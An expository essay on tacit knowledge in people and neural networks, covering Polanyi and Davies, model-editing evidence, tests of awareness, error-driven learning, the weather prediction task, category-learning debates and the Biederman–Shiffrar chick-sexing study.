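# Tacit knowledge in trained perception and judgement, and whether self-report can reveal it

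## What tacit knowledge is and how it is tested

Tacit knowledge is learned information that guides a person's or machine's judgements but that the person or machine cannot fully state. A common example is recognising a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd, at an odd angle and after years apart, but can say little about how they did it beyond "it looked like her". Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with this case and drew from it his most quoted line, "we can know more than we can tell".

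Polanyi qualified the slogan with an example that Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) retell in their review of the debate in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*. Police forces used the Identikit, a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, to help witnesses assemble a likeness. A witness who could not describe a face could often build one. The kit let her convey some of what she could not put into words, but she still could not explain how she matched each drawn nose to the face she remembered. How much people can tell depends partly on how one asks them, and this causes much of the difficulty in testing for tacit knowledge.

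Polanyi's explanation was that a knower attends *from* clues *to* the whole they form. Someone driving in a nail relies on the feel of the hammer in the palm but attends to the nail, and a pianist who starts attending to his fingers falters. On this view, asking someone to list the clues interferes with the skill. Nonaka and Takeuchi, writing on management in 1995, treated tacit knowledge as content that people can convert into metaphors, models and hypotheses. Tsoukas replied in 2003 that conversion loses the part that Polanyi thought could not be put into words. Neither view can be right about every case, because people and machines fail to explain their judgements for different reasons.

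### Four reasons for silence

The simplest reason people can't describe what they know is that they lack the words. A nurse who says that a patient "looks wrong" may see the colour of the skin but have no name for the shade, even though she can point to it on a colour chart.

In other cases the information never reaches the process that produces speech. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that speakers know the grammar of their language in this way, since its rules shape every sentence they utter but most speakers could not state them. A richer vocabulary would not help much, because a speaker who learns the word "subjunctive" still has to work out from examples, as a linguist would, when she uses the subjunctive.

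An account can also be true but incomplete. Suppose a loan officer says that she goes by income and existing debts. A regression over several hundred of her decisions might confirm this and also show that the applicant's postcode influences her decisions nearly as much. Judgement researchers call income, debts and postcode cues, meaning features of the input that carry information about the right answer. The regression estimates each one's cue weight, which is how strongly it influences her judgement. Her omission of postcode is easy to miss because everything she did say is true.

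Finally, a system may be unwilling to report what it knows. A poker player who has noticed an opponent's nervous habit keeps it to himself. His knowledge is not tacit, because he could state it in one sentence, but his silence looks the same as the nurse's. Changing what he stands to gain by talking would distinguish the two cases. A language model's failure to answer may likewise not be a sign of tacit knowledge, because developers train models to decline some questions.

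### Davies's definition

Tacit knowledge may seem to fit a distinction that Gilbert Ryle drew in 1945 between knowing how and knowing that. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an ability, whereas knowing that London is in the United Kingdom is knowledge of a fact. Ryle argued against the idea that intelligent action always requires consulting a fact or rule first. People can consult a rule well or badly, so consulting it intelligently would require consulting a further rule, and so on without end.

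Tacit knowledge fits only loosely into Ryle's category of knowing how. Someone who tells cats from dogs by the shape of their pupils has an ability, but it rests on information that an onlooker could write down, namely that cats have slit pupils. Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that gives no way to find out whether the person is using that information. Finding out requires an account of what goes on in the person's mind.

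The philosopher Martin Davies defined tacit knowledge in 1990, in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) places his definition between two simpler notions, explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge because it stores sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and looks them up. Conformity requires only that behaviour fit a rule, so the same behaviour can conform to several rules. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat", and if the pictures are ordinary ones it conforms equally to "slit pupils mean cat". W. V. Quine had pressed this point against Chomsky in 1970, asking what could make one set of rules the right one if many sets fit what speakers say and the speakers represent none of them explicitly.

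Davies answered that tacit knowledge requires a common cause, a condition he called causal systematicity. Budding's toy network, for example, completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin", and several differently worded inputs about the Eiffel Tower all lead to "Paris". The network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if one internal mechanism mediates all those transitions, but not if it has memorised each sentence along a separate path, even though its answers would be identical. Davies also required that the inputs and outputs mean something (semantic description) and that inputs alike in meaning share some physical property that sends them down the same path (syntactic structure, though "syntactic" here does not refer to grammar).

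An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by altering parts of them. Altering the shared mechanism changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower together, whereas altering one memorised path affects only one sentence. Good performance on familiar examples would not distinguish the networks. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes experiments from 2017 showing that large neural networks can fit even randomly assigned labels perfectly, which is pure memorisation. The experiments also showed that networks of the same design generalise well when the labels follow a real pattern.

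Some philosophers object to the word "knowledge" here because a speaker may follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts to formulate it. They also object that a belief can normally be used for many purposes, whereas a tacitly known rule of grammar is used only for sentences. Budding sets the objection aside and keeps the term because it is useful in explanations. Epistemologists also disagree about whether a reliable judgement must be backed by reasons to count as knowledge.

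### Whether neural networks qualify

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail his definition. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest design, each layer takes the numbers x from the layer before and computes σ(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The hidden state is the set of numbers, called activations, that the network computes between input and output. A single activation seldom stands for a single thing.

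In a symbolic program the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs, but in a network the pattern of numbers for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs somewhat from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". The two phrases therefore share no fixed physical property, and nothing guarantees that they set off the same mechanism. Davies concluded that without syntactic structure there is no causal systematicity either.

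Budding replies that he asked for too much. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that this similarity is enough, provided that it steers similar inputs into the same processing. That it does so is an empirical claim, and her main evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a fact. They corrupted a model's hidden state until it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored the numbers piece by piece to see which piece brought the right answer back. This led them to certain modules in the middle layers. They then rewrote the weights of one such module so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model also gave the new location when the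 prompt was paraphrased, and most unrelated facts stayed as they were, which is roughly what one would expect from a common cause.

Budding grants that the results fit this pattern only roughly. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some changed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues reported a more awkward result a year later in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the search had located the fact. If "Rome" can be installed in a module that did not hold "Paris", then a successful edit is weak evidence about what that module was doing beforehand. The results still suggest that paraphrases share some processing, but they do not show where it happens. Budding's case also rests on GPT-J, a small and early model by present standards. She considers it reasonable to assume that newer models behave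 in the same way, but she has not tested this.

The example also shows a difference between Davies's notion and Polanyi's. Davies's definition concerns how a system holds information, and a system may hold a fact in its weights and still be able to report it, as GPT-J can report that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Davies's account can therefore show that a piece of information guides behaviour, but the everyday notion of tacit knowledge also requires that the system cannot state the information, which needs separate evidence.

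### Collins's objection

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that machines have the kind of tacit knowledge that matters most. Chuma and colleagues summarise the three kinds he distinguishes. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, for instance because nobody has taken the trouble to write it down. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, and engineers can make it explicit in the sense that they can build a machine that does the same thing. Collective tacit knowledge is part of a community's practice, and Collins sees no foreseeable way to make it explicit. He used this argument against expert systems in 1990 and against deep learning in 2018.

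*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) applies the idea of tacit knowledge to language models. It uses a 2014 study in which physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves. They had relied largely on a sense of the field built up through conversation, mostly spoken, within small closed groups of experts. A model trained on text has no access to those conversations.

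Collins and Thorne disagree with Budding less than it seems, because they ask which information enters a network at all, while she asks whether information that has entered can take the form of a common cause. A network could satisfy Davies's definition for every fact it has absorbed and still lack what physicists tell one another in informal conversation. Only one episode in one field supports the claim that models *do not* currently reach such talk. A laboratory could partly test the stronger claim, that they *cannot*, by recording and transcribing its meetings, but the transcripts would capture only part of the knowledge if Collins is right that it resides in the community's practice.

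### The logic of the test

To show that a person or a model has tacit knowledge of a cue, an experimenter has to show that behaviour tracks the cue and that self-report does not. The first is comparatively straightforward. The experimenter can vary the cue while holding everything else fixed and see whether the judgement changes, or estimate the cue's weight from many past judgements. The second is harder because the evidence is a failure to mention the cue, which can happen for many reasons other than tacit knowledge.

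In *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems* (1994), the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St John reviewed experiments said to show learning without awareness. They set two conditions for showing this. The learner's report must concern the information that drives the behaviour, and the report test must be as sensitive as the behavioural one, so that it detects whatever the learner could consciously report. They found unconscious learning unproven by these standards in every area they reviewed.

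An invented experiment shows why they insisted on asking about the information the learner actually used. A learner sorts 100 drawings of animals into cats and dogs and is told after each whether she was right. The correct answer depends on the pupils, but she has never looked at them and sorts by the ears. In 90 of the drawings the ears and pupils indicate the same answer, so she scores 90 out of 100. The experimenter asks what she noticed about the eyes, she says "nothing", and he concludes that she has tacit knowledge of the pupil rule. In fact she doesn't know that rule. She used a different one, which she could have stated if he had asked an open question. The ten drawings in which ears and pupils conflict would have shown him the mistake, because she got all ten wrong and someone with tacit knowledge of the pupil rule would have got them right.

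People can make the same error about machines. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that an image classifier that recognised horses well relied, for some pictures, on a watermark found on horse photographs in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so nobody could have detected this from the classifier's score. Asking which features of a horse it used would have wrongly assumed that it always relied on the horse.

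A test's sensitivity depends on how much evidence it collects. Suppose a learner gets 240 of 400 two-way choices right. Guessing would give about 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so her score is four standard deviations above chance and she has almost certainly learned something. If the experimenter then asks her once, in an interview, what rule she followed, she may well think a faint hunch is not worth mentioning, even if it was enough to get her 40 extra choices right. A fairer report test would show her the drawings again, encourage guesses and repeat the question many times. It would also offer candidate cues to choose from, as the Identikit offers a witness a choice of noses.

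The fault of generous report tests is that a learner may pass them using tacit knowledge. If she picks "slit pupils" from a list because it feels right, she may be drawing on the same inarticulate knowledge that guided her sorting, and she would pass even if she could not state the rule unprompted. So failing a generous test is good evidence that knowledge is tacit, but passing one does not settle whether it is. The stories philosophers often cite about professional sorters of day-old chicks have to meet the same two conditions.

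Experimenters who study neural networks have some advantages over psychologists. They can control what a model learns through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on new examples to adjust its weights. This lets them teach the model a chosen cue and then ask it about that cue, though they still need to check for correlated cues, as psychologists do with people. They can also examine a network's hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to find out whether the network's judgements depend on it, experimenters have to change the hidden states and see whether the judgements change too.

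## How feedback trains judgements that learners may not be able to explain

Feedback can teach a learner to use a cue without describing the cue. The simplest known procedure for learning from feedback consists only of adjusting numbers slightly after each mistake. Engineers train neural networks with versions of it, and psychologists have used a closely related procedure since the 1970s to model how animals and people learn which events predict others.

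### Learning from error

Take a learner that has to judge whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each cue is a number x, equal to 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and each cue has a weight w. The learner multiplies every cue by its weight and adds up the results. It then turns the total into a probability that the animal is a cat:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

A total of 0 gives p = 0.5, a large positive total gives a p close to 1, and a large negative total gives a p close to 0. A learner that computes p in this way is a logistic judge. Feedback then arrives as another number, y, which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The difference y − p is the error, and each weight changes in proportion to the error and to its own cue:

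Δw = η(y − p)x

The learning rate, η, sets the step size. If p was too low, the error is positive and the weights of all the cues that were present go up. If p was too high, they go down. An absent cue has x = 0, so its weight doesn't change. The formula comes from calculus and changes the weights in the direction that most steeply reduces log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes.

Suppose slit pupils are the only cue present, their weight starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the animal is a cat on two consecutive trials. On the first trial the total is 0, so p is 0.50 and the error is 0.50. The weight rises by 0.5 × 0.50 × 1, to 0.25. On the second trial the same cue gives p = 0.56, so the error is 0.44 and the weight rises by 0.22, to 0.47. A third photograph with slit pupils would get p = 0.62. The steps shrink as the predictions improve, and a dog with slit pupils would lower the weight.

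None of these steps requires the learner to use or store a sentence such as "cats have slit pupils". After the second trial it has a weight of 0.47. It need not remember either photograph, and a different series of trials could have produced the same weight. To put the cue into words, the learner would need another process that reads the weight and names what x stands for. People often have such a process, but the weight would guide their judgements just as well without it.

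All the cues present on a trial share one error, so a new cue gains little weight when another cue already predicts the outcome. The psychologist Leon Kamin found this effect in rats in the 1960s. He first taught the rats that a noise preceded an electric shock, then presented the noise and a light together before further shocks. The rats showed little fear of the light on its own, because the noise already predicted the shock and left almost no error to raise the light's weight. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner built the shared error into a model of animal learning in 1972, and Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower applied the same kind of rule to people learning categories in 1988.

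### Cues that nobody chose

In the example, someone had already decided that slit pupils were a cue. A network with several layers receives only the brightness of each pixel and has to build its cues from these. Its last layer works like the logistic judge, except that its inputs are the outputs of units in the layer before. Those units have incoming weights of their own, which also change with the error:

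Δu = η(y − p) · w · g′ · x

In this formula, u is the weight from an input x into a unit, w is the weight from that unit to the final judgement, and g′ is the slope of the unit's non-linear function, or how much its output would change if its total changed slightly. A unit with a large w had a large influence on the judgement, so its incoming weights change more. Deeper networks repeat the multiplication layer by layer, a method called backpropagation that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. After training on many photographs, some units respond to edges, others to fur or ears, and others to patterns that nobody has a word for, so the developers can't readily describe those cues either.

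The procedure raises the weight of anything that predicts the answer in the training examples, whether or not it has anything to do with cats. Suppose the owner photographed all her cats on the same carpet, so that slit pupils and carpet were both present on the two trials above. Both weights would rise by 0.25 and then by 0.19, to 0.44. The learner would then give p = 0.61 to a photograph that showed the carpet but no slit pupils. More photographs of cats on that carpet would make the problem worse. Only photographs of cats elsewhere, or of dogs on the carpet, would produce errors that make the two weights differ.

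In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that they had trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems, and that networks could also identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from one source showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from another, so the source was a strong predictor of pneumonia in the pooled images but useless at a new hospital. A learning rule that picks up any predictive cue can also be useful, because it lets image classifiers find genuine features that no expert had named.

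People pick up accidental cues too, even when they have a rule to follow. *Asking the right questions* (Kalra, 2025), a review of research on category learning, describes an experiment in which the experimenters gave participants a complicated but verbalisable rule for sorting items by shape. They did not mention that one category contained more items in warm colours and the other more in cool colours. In the test, participants responded more slowly when an item's colour pointed to one category and its shape to the other, so both colour and the rule influenced their judgements. Response times cannot show whether participants had noticed this.

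### Perceptual learning

Psychologists who study perceptual learning ask how practice changes what people can see, hear or feel. In one of the field's founding experiments, in 1955, James and Eleanor Gibson showed people a scribbled coil and asked them to pick out its exact copies from a pack of similar scribbles. People improved over repeated runs, although nobody told them whether their choices were right. The Gibsons concluded that people had learned to detect differences that had been in the drawings all along, such as how tightly the coil was wound.

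Later researchers used simpler stimuli and much more practice. In 1991 Avi Karni and Dov Sagi trained people to spot a small patch of lines tilted differently from the lines around it. They improved largely in the part of the visual field where they had practised. If they had only learned an instruction such as "look for the tilted lines", they could have followed it anywhere in the visual field, so the result suggests a kind of learning that is hard to put into words. But the learning is less tied to location than it first seemed. In 2008 Lu-Qi Xiao and colleagues showed that people could transfer a skill to a new part of the visual field if they had also practised a different task there.

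Alexander Petrov, Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu proposed in 2005 that much of this learning changes only how strongly signals from the early stages of vision count towards the decision, and leaves those stages themselves unchanged. On this account, the trained observer resembles the logistic judge, with the visual system's responses as cues. The resemblance is only partial, because people can improve at many perceptual tasks without feedback, as the Gibsons' participants did, while the rule Δw = η(y − p)x needs feedback to supply y.

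### Predicting the weather

Psychologists have argued most about insight in the weather prediction task, where feedback is essential and the cues are easy to name. One, two or three of four cards, each with a different geometric pattern, appear on a screen. The participant predicts rain or sunshine and then sees the actual weather. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) describes the standard version in detail. One strong card goes with rain 75% of the time, and the other goes with sunshine 75% of the time. Each of the two weak cards favours one outcome by only 57% to 43%. Experimenters usually count a prediction as correct if it matches the likelier weather for that combination of cards, even if the other weather then appears.

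The designers made the weather partly random so that remembering particular trials would help little. This let them test whether people with amnesia, who form few new conscious memories, could still learn the task. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck (1994) found in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* that they could. Amnesic patients and healthy participants improved at the same rate, from 50% correct to about 65%. The healthy participants did better only after about 50 trials, presumably because their memories had begun to help.

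The patients could say almost nothing about the task afterwards. They scored at the very bottom on the debriefing questions, including one about how many different cards there had been (Kemény, 2014, *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*). People with Parkinson's disease, which damages a brain system involved in learning habits, showed the opposite pattern. They answered the debriefing questions as well as healthy people but predicted the weather no better than chance, especially early on. Together, these results seemed to show that learning to predict and learning to report depend on different parts of the brain.

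The evidence from amnesia is weaker than it looks. A patient who consciously followed a rule during the task could have forgotten it by the debriefing, and would then answer as if she had never known it. Other groups of amnesic patients have done badly at the task from the start. Healthy people may also learn the task differently from amnesic patients.

In *How do People Solve the "Weather Prediction" Task?*, Gluck, Shohamy and Myers (2002) studied the strategies healthy people use in this task. They compared each participant's predictions with those expected from someone strictly following a given strategy. Participants using the multi-cue strategy, which is ideal, combine what all the cards predict. Those using the one-cue strategy rely on only one card, and those using the singleton strategy learn what each card means when it appears alone and guess when cards appear together. The singleton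 strategy was the most common at first. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*, a later review, puts its share early in the experiment at 80–90%.

Gluck and colleagues had taken the strategies from what participants said they were doing, so the descriptions were useful as a set. Individually, however, people often named a strategy other than the one that best fitted their predictions. The mismatch could reflect poor self-knowledge or an error in the fitting method. The method always picks the closest strategy on the experimenters' list and, as Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues point out, doesn't test whether the runner-up fits significantly worse. Someone who keeps changing her mind can easily end up in the singleton group.

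Accuracy alone is even weaker evidence of how people solve the task. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues ran a version with cartoon sea animals in place of cards. Going by their list of trials, a participant who chose "sun" whenever one particular strongly predictive animal was present, and "snow" whenever it was absent, would be correct on 86 of the 93 scored trials. She could easily state that rule. A score of 65 or 70% is therefore no evidence that a participant has combined several cues in a way she cannot describe.

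### Asking about each card

Learners who are asked about their strategy may also never have had one. The logistic judge has only four weights, which are not a strategy in Gluck's sense. Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, therefore asked about the cards. Participants rated how well each card predicted the weather and how much they had relied on it, after each block of trials in one experiment and after every trial in another. The researchers then compared the reliance ratings with cue weights estimated from the participants' predictions, using a regression over a moving window of trials.

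Participants did far better on these questions than the earlier work suggested. They knew which cards were informative and accurately rated how much they relied on each one. According to Kemény's summary of the results, they learned the strong cards very early and soon recognised their importance, and learned the weak cards later.

Lagnado and colleagues also argued that gradual learning could look like a series of simple strategies. Every weight starts at 0 and every p at 0.5. Under the update rule, a strong card's weight at first moves by an average of η × 0.25 each time the card appears, because the favoured weather follows 75% of the time. A weak card's weight moves by an average of only η × 0.07. For a while, the judge's predictions depend almost entirely on the strong cards, and an observer could mistake this for a decision to ignore the weak ones.

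The learners in Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues' study partly fit this account. Most of the 22 adults relied first on the strong animals and only secondarily on the weak ones. But when both strong animals appeared and pointed to opposite answers, the weak ones made no difference. In the logistic judge, the two strong cues would cancel out and a weak cue would decide the answer. People may therefore be doing something other than adding up weights. However, only eight of the 100 trials presented this conflict, and the learners may have needed longer training to use the weak cues.

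Participants in the 2006 experiments probably did better partly because of when they were asked, as well as what they were asked. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, included promptness among their conditions for a fair test of awareness, since learners may forget what they knew. But asking during the task may change how people think about it, because they have to rate four cards after every trial. Lagnado and colleagues found that the ratings did not affect accuracy, which is reassuring, but the ratings could still have changed how people reached their judgements.

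Kemény asked primary school children after each prediction whether they had guessed, followed intuition, thought they knew, remembered the answer or known a rule. The children most often reported guessing or intuition, and on those trials they did no better than chance. By the last block, they beat chance when they said they remembered the answer or knew a rule. This suggests that the children learned little they couldn't report, though only 15 of the 28 who did the real task gave enough answers of each kind to analyse.

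*Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2016) compared learning from feedback with learning by watching cards and weather appear together. Cutting the training time from 7 seconds to 3 left both groups with less explicit knowledge, but reduced accuracy only in those who learned by watching. This suggests that some of the feedback group's accuracy did not depend on knowledge they could report. Healthy adults therefore normally have some insight into the cards, but it may be incomplete.

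### One learning system or two

The psychologists F. Gregory Ashby and W. Todd Maddox argue that people have separate systems for learning categories they can describe and categories they can't. In their theory, COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"), people use the verbal system to test rules, which they hold in working memory until feedback arrives. The implicit system gradually links what a person sees to a response. It depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where feedback triggers a release of dopamine that strengthens recently active connections.

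Experimenters test the theory with two kinds of category, often using discs filled with stripes that vary in width and tilt. In a rule-based task, one feature determines the category, so that wide stripes mean category A whatever their tilt. In an information-integration task, the boundary between categories runs diagonally across a plot of width against tilt, and a disc belongs to A if a weighted sum of the two is large enough. Few people could put that rule into words, because width and tilt have no common unit. The tasks differ little for a logistic judge, because both require a weighted sum, with one weight equal to zero in the rule-based task.

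COVIS predicts that delayed feedback should impair information-integration learning but not rule-based learning. Learners can hold a rule in working memory for several seconds, but by then the connections that produced an information-integration response are no longer active, and dopamine strengthens the wrong ones. Maddox, Ashby and Corey Bohil tested this in 2003 and found that delaying feedback by a few seconds lowered accuracy on information-integration categories but did not impair rule-based learning. With delayed feedback, more participants in the information-integration task fell back on simple rules that could not solve it. Maddox and David Ing reported the same pattern in 2005 using a rule-based task that also required two features, which answered the objection that the original rule-based task was simpler.

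Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish object that such a difference need not mean two systems. Suppose a single quantity, how much a person has learned, determines her accuracy on both tasks. A small reduction in it might take her from 96% to 94% on an easy task and from 80% to 70% on a hard one. An experimenter who expected two systems would then conclude that he had disrupted one of them. Newell and his colleagues instead plot accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other across all conditions. If one quantity determines both, the points should fall on a single rising curve. In 2010 they applied this test to an experiment in which a second task had seemed to disrupt only rule-based learning. In three modified repetitions, the points fell on one curve.

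In experiments published in 2012, they confirmed that delayed feedback selectively harmed information-integration learning, and a single curve did not fit the points. But the harm disappeared when they filled the delay with a fixed pattern instead of a picture that looked more like the striped discs. The delay was just as long, so the timing of dopamine cannot be the whole explanation. The similar picture may have interfered with people's memory of the disc they had just judged.

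A later dispute about delayed feedback followed the same course. J. David Smith and colleagues found that withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials severely impaired information-integration learning but spared rule-based learning. As *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback* (2021) recounts, Mike Le Pelley and colleagues replied that the two tasks differed in difficulty. When they tested a rule that combined two features, delaying feedback affected rule learning much as it affected information-integration learning. But Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, noted that Le Pelley's team had also changed the stimuli, so either change could explain the new result. They also reproduced the original difference, so the remaining disagreement is about its cause.

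Two findings in Kalra's review are harder to explain by difficulty. In one set of experiments, Matthew Crossley, Ashby and others trained people on stimuli that they could sort by a simple rule, then tested them on new stimuli where, according to the theory, only the implicit system could supply the right answer. People passed the test only if their feedback during training had been immediate rather than delayed. In another experiment, telling people the best strategy in advance helped them with rule-based categories but not with information-integration ones. *REFRESH* (2021), which presents a single-system model of categorisation, concedes that the model will probably not account for every such effect.

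The number of learning systems matters less to tacit knowledge than the dispute might suggest. One system that adjusts weights could learn both sets of striped-disc categories, and a person might be able to state the result only when a single weight mattered. Two systems could also both produce knowledge that people can report. The delay experiments measured accuracy and fitted strategies to responses, which does not show whether participants could have described the diagonal boundary if asked well. The failure of advance instruction is more informative, because it suggests that even people given the right words still have to learn the judgement by practice.

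## What chick-sexing experts knew and what they could say

Chick sexers sort newly hatched chicks into males and females. Writers on the mind often cite them as experts who cannot explain their judgements, and philosophers use their story as an example of knowledge without reasons. Trade magazines from the 1930s and an experiment from the 1980s suggest that the story is only partly accurate. Discover's *Your Brain Knows a Lot More Than You Realize*, an extract from the neuroscientist David Eagleman's book *Incognito* (2011), gives the popular version. In it, male and female chicks look almost exactly alike, and the professionals could not say which visual cues told them apart. A master therefore said yes or no to each of an apprentice's choices, and after some weeks the apprentice could sort chicks too, without knowing how. On this account, sexers learn much as the logistic judge does, from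 feedback alone.

### How people learned the trade

Egg producers want to remove males early, because males lay nothing, eat feed and crowd the pullets (young females). Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Chick Sexing News* (1934) reported a small trial in which 100 male chicks ate 30% more feed in ten days than 100 females. Farmers used to wait about a month for the males' combs to appear. In 1924, according to Oregon State University, Kiyoshi Masui, Shigeo Hashimoto and Isamu Ono developed a way to tell the sexes apart just after hatching. They had found that male chicks, unlike females, have a slight bump at the vent, the opening below the tail, so the method began with a cue that its inventors could state in one sentence.

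Chick sexing is hard partly because females can have a bump too. Beeson (1934), in *Chick Sexing*, wrote that about 40% of females still have a noticeable one at hatching, and that its shape varies a good deal. He was learning the method from an illustrated textbook that described six types of male and four of female. When readers wrote to ask whether sexing required an extra sense that only a few Japanese people had, he replied, "There is no mystery to it." After two weeks of occasional practice he was right about 80% of the time, and several students on a two-week course that year did about as well. He didn't think anyone could learn from the textbook without live chicks, but two other early learners told him that it would be extremely hard to classify what they saw without the textbook.

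In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed five professional sexers with an average of 24 years in the job. All five had trained by sexing live chicks and having experts check their answers. None remembered seeing pictures or diagrams of the relevant parts, even though one had attended a special school. Their training was therefore fairly close to the popular story.

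To sex a chick, the sexer holds it in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and spreads the vent with thumbs and forefinger to expose a bump about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. Biederman and Shiffrar watched one sexer look at each bead for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb. The five professionals said they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy. At their best they were right 99.4% of the time, at 960 birds an hour. Reaching that level had taken them two to six years, at roughly a million birds a year, and several said they had spent the time learning all the rare types.

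The pay explains why sexers worked to become so accurate. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each bird sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything. Per thousand birds, a sexer at 99.4% would have made $7.84, one at 98% would have made $2.80, and one who had just reached 95% would have owed the hatchery $8.

Biederman and Shiffrar trust the sexers' figures because hatcheries kept careful records for this purpose. However, the records may slightly overstate the sexers' accuracy, because some sexers admitted to hiding possible mistakes by putting doubtful chicks with the males, where presumably nobody would check them again.

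### Finding the rule

Biederman first came across the problem in a psychology textbook, which reproduced 18 pictures of chicks' vents that T. H. Canfield had published in 1941. He studied them on and off for almost twenty years without finding what distinguished the males from the females. Most of the other psychologists he asked failed too.

He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male's bead was convex and the female's was flat or concave. They showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, and he agreed that the difference indicated the sex. Some of the sexers described the shapes in their own words, calling males "round" and females "pointy".

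Carlson supplied the location for the rule, and the psychologists described the shape. His agreement with their description is weaker evidence of what he could articulate than the circles he drew, because he only had to recognise the description. The words "round" and "pointy" are better evidence than his agreement, because they show that at least some sexers could state a cue that was roughly right.

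### One minute of instruction

To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar showed Canfield's 18 pictures to 36 students and staff at two universities who knew nothing about chick sexing. The novices knew that half of the pictures showed males. They judged each picture by intuition and got no feedback. One group then spent about a minute with an instruction sheet. Its instructions were to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above them. A male would look round and full there, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female would look either flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. The novices then judged the same pictures again in a different order. Five professionals also judged the pictures.

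| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Correct if each type were as common as in a real flock |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who got no instruction scored 59.0% the first time they saw the pictures and 54.1% the second, so seeing the pictures twice was not enough to produce the improvement. The paper reports that half of the 36 novices got no instruction, but it gives results for 16 rather than 18 and doesn't explain the difference. It also gives the novices' initial score as 60.5% in one place and 62% in another. A more serious weakness is that the novices were not randomly assigned to get the instruction sheet. All the instructed novices came from one university and all the uninstructed ones from the other. But the groups started with similar scores, and the choice of university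 would not easily explain a rise of more than 20 points.

The novices got no feedback, so they cannot have improved by gradually correcting weights. They had been told what to look for and could apply those instructions at once, as people can with rule-based categories.

The professionals scored only 72%, though they are right more than 98% of the time at work, partly because Canfield had chosen his pictures to show rare and difficult types. Biederman and Shiffrar needed difficult pictures so that the experts would make some mistakes. Canfield had also counted the types in a sample of 10,000 chicks. Two types made up 64% of the males, for example, while another two made up less than 1%. Biederman and Shiffrar used these counts to give common types more weight, which produced the right-hand column of the table. The professionals never missed the most common types, so their score rose to 84.1%,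 closing about half of the gap with their accuracy at work.

Biederman and Shiffrar guessed that the photographs caused the rest. With a live chick, a sexer can squeeze and release the vent and watch the bead change shape. Most of the professionals had misgivings about working from pictures. The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. They had never opened a vent, and Beeson reported that the Japanese instructors' advice was to "learn to see with your fingers".

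### The same mistakes

People who use different cues can get the same score, but they tend to make different mistakes. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore calculated the proportion of each group that judged each picture correctly, and correlated these proportions across the 18 pictures. The correlation between novices and professionals was .21 before the novices received instruction and .82 afterwards. The instructed novices' pattern of errors was then more like the professionals' than like their own from a minute earlier, where the correlation was .63. Among novices who received no instruction, the first and second attempts correlated at .87.

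With only eighteen pictures, both correlations are imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% interval is about .57 to .93 for the correlation of .82, and about −.28 to .62 for the correlation of .21. The change is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In one picture of a female, the concave bead looked convex from the camera's angle, and all five professionals called the chick a male. This error suggests that they were judging by the bead's shape, since someone who relied on a quite different cue would have had no particular reason to make it.

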